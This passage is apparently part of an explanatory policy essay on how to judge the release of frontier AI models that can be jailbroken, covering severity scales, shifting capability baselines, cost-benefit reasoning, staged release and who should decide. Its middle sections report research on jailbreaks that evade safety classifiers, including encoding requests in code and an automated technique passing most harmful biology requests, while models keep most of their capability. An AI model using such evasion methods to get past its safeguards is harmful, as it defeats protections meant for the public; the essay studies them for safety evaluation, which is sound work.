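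A severity grade also doesn't determine what to do about a jailbreak. Security teams learned this from CVSS, a standard system that scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from CVSS and two other tools, EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide how to respond. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids. But its draft doesn't specify a level at which a developer should withdraw a model, and neither scale can grade a jailbreak that nobody has found.

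### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that was already in a vast number of programs when the flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a grade can change over time. In its hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021 and no other tool could have found it then, so the capability gain is large. If the jailbreak technique worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, but raters could still raise the final level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software.

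Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output. The flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

That result is reasonable because defenders can now find the flaw too. But the gain would also fall to zero if a competitor released a poorly guarded model that could find unknown flaws of the same kind, which would give attackers a new ability and make nobody safer. Neither scale, as published or reported, distinguishes between these two reasons for a low score.

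If each release is judged against the last, including those from competitors, the accepted level of danger can therefore keep rising. Suppose raters ignore any increase in danger below 10%. Eight releases in a row could each add 9% and pass, almost doubling the danger.

A single careless company can raise the baseline much faster. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of developing a hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. If Grok 4.5 counts as an available tool, anything it can do once jailbroken no longer counts as a gain from jailbreaking another model. The company with the worst safeguards would then set the standard for all the others. Open-weight models raise the baseline permanently.

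Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison when it said that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Officials were not persuaded by it in June. Both sides had a point. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to patch one jailbreak, because blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere stops almost nobody and takes a tool away from defenders. But it is a poor rule for a whole industry, since it doesn't address whether the existing danger is acceptable.

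A regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a particular date and moving it only when defenders have caught up, or by setting a limit on total danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that companies agree on common practices.

### How capable a jailbroken model remains

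Anthropic found in earlier tests that some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax, and it gave developers a reason to hope that even a universal jailbreak would be of little use to an attacker.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tax still applies to stronger models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty, British and American government testers, and published research. They tested each one on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

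When jailbroken, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as it could. In percentage points, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1. On every set of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lost less partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the text in code, and stronger models can read codes that weaker ones can't.

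Jailbreaks did more damage on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least.

The most worrying result came from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique. It got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers on the three models Anthropic protects with them, and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. Some of the complicated codes also got past the classifier often, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that prompts better at evading the classifier produced worse answers.

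The experiment measured evasion and ability on different questions, so it doesn't show how useful the answers to the 25 harmful requests were. Multiple-choice tests also make losses in ability look smaller than they are, because random guessing gets some answers right. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so a fall from 85% to 79% is a loss of 7% of the whole score but 10% of the part above guessing.

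Performance may drop more on long tasks that a model carries out by itself. In a preliminary test of one such task, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training. But OpenAI's best jailbreak barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of hacking tasks, so an attacker who can choose among jailbreaks may avoid most of the loss.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough) should not rely on jailbroken answers being poor. By that standard, a safety case for Fable 5 would have to assume that a universal jailbreak gives an attacker nearly all of Mythos 5's capabilities. On the same assumption, a thorough jailbreak of a leading model will usually score high for capability gain on either scale, at least until other models catch up.

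### Benefits that outweigh the expected harm

A release can also be justified if its benefits exceed its expected harm. Societies usually judge cars and medicines this way. It is the only one of the five standards that includes what people lose when a model is unavailable or refuses legitimate work.

The calculation needs numbers that nobody has. Suppose Fable 5's public release is worth $5 billion a year and a catastrophe caused by its misuse would cost $1 trillion. Leaving smaller harms aside, the release is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Estimates of 0.1 points and 1 point would therefore lead to opposite decisions, and no evidence available in June could establish which was closer to the truth.

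The benefits counted should also be only those that public release adds. The experts who signed Alex Stamos's letter stressed how much the model helped defenders. But Anthropic had already given vetted defenders Mythos 5, and Fable 5 passed much of the public's security work to the weaker Opus 4.8, so releasing Fable 5 to everyone may have added only modestly to cybersecurity. Public release was probably much more valuable for ordinary programming, research and writing, and that value would count in its favour.

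The people who benefit are also not always the people at risk. A developer earns money from every customer, while a successful attack may hurt a hospital that has never used the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion that includes many groups. By this standard, Fable 5's release was defensible in June, but nobody had shown that it was justified.

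### Less than full public release

A developer that can't meet the chosen standard may still be able to offer the model to some people or for some purposes.

With trusted-partner access, only vetted organisations can use the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations when Fable 5 returned to everyone. This greatly reduces the number of possible attackers and makes each user easier to identify. But Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so more depends on the vetting and on each partner's security. Officials suspected in June that a China-linked group had already gained access to a Mythos model. As with verified accounts, legitimate users who can't get through the vetting can't use the model.

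A developer can also release a model to everyone but withhold certain functions. In September 2026, OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed at the Critical level for hacking. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full abilities.

How much protection this gives depends on how the developer withholds the function. If the publisher never gives its chatbot the last chapter, no prompt can extract the murderer's name, but a jailbreak could extract it if the chatbot has the chapter and is only instructed not to reveal the name. A model that merely refuses a task still has the ability to do it, and the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that a good jailbreak would restore most of that ability.

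In a staged release, the developer starts with few users or narrow functions and expands as evidence accumulates. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, blocking almost all biology use in June and allowing most of it in August. Starting small limits the damage from early mistakes. If one user in 50,000 finds a serious jailbreak each week, a trial with 1,000 users will produce one about every 50 weeks, while a public release to a million users will produce 20 a week. But a trial that small will probably end before anyone finds a serious jailbreak. Early users are also likely to be more trustworthy than the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

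The developer can also keep the model to itself. This prevents outsiders from jailbreaking it, though not from stealing it, and denies the public all its benefits. Withholding the model makes the most sense when a single misuse could be catastrophic and irreversible. The protection may be temporary if competitors soon release something similar, but even a few months can give defenders time to repair their systems.

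Developers can reverse any of these choices for a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours on 12 June. Releasing an open-weight model is final, so developers should have much stronger evidence before they do it.

### Who should decide

At present developers make most of these decisions themselves. They know the most about their models, but they profit from releasing them and bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute found that company frameworks sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority. Staff need that clarity in a crisis so they know who can stop a release. The Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits.

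Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It has offered designated government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Such rules would protect the public if they were strict, and would protect Anthropic from losing business to less careful competitors.

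The US government has shown that it is willing to intervene without such a process. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the June order as unprecedented. A government has more right than a company to decide which risks the public should bear, but the US government published no standard for Fable 5 to meet. Senator Mark Warner has called for consistent standards, which would address that weakness while preserving the government's right to act.

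Independent testers have a smaller stake in the outcome, but they usually depend on developers for access and can't block a release. Their work also remains a small part of the evidence. iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests.

Testers can estimate how long a jailbreak takes to find and what it adds to an attacker's abilities. But whether a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe is worth the benefits is a political question that tests can't answer. In the most defensible arrangement, a legislature or an accountable regulator would set limits on acceptable risk before a release, independent testers would check the safeguards against those limits, and the developer would have to show that its model qualifies. If such limits had existed in June, Anthropic would have known before the launch whether a minor jailbreak was enough to take Fable 5 off the market.
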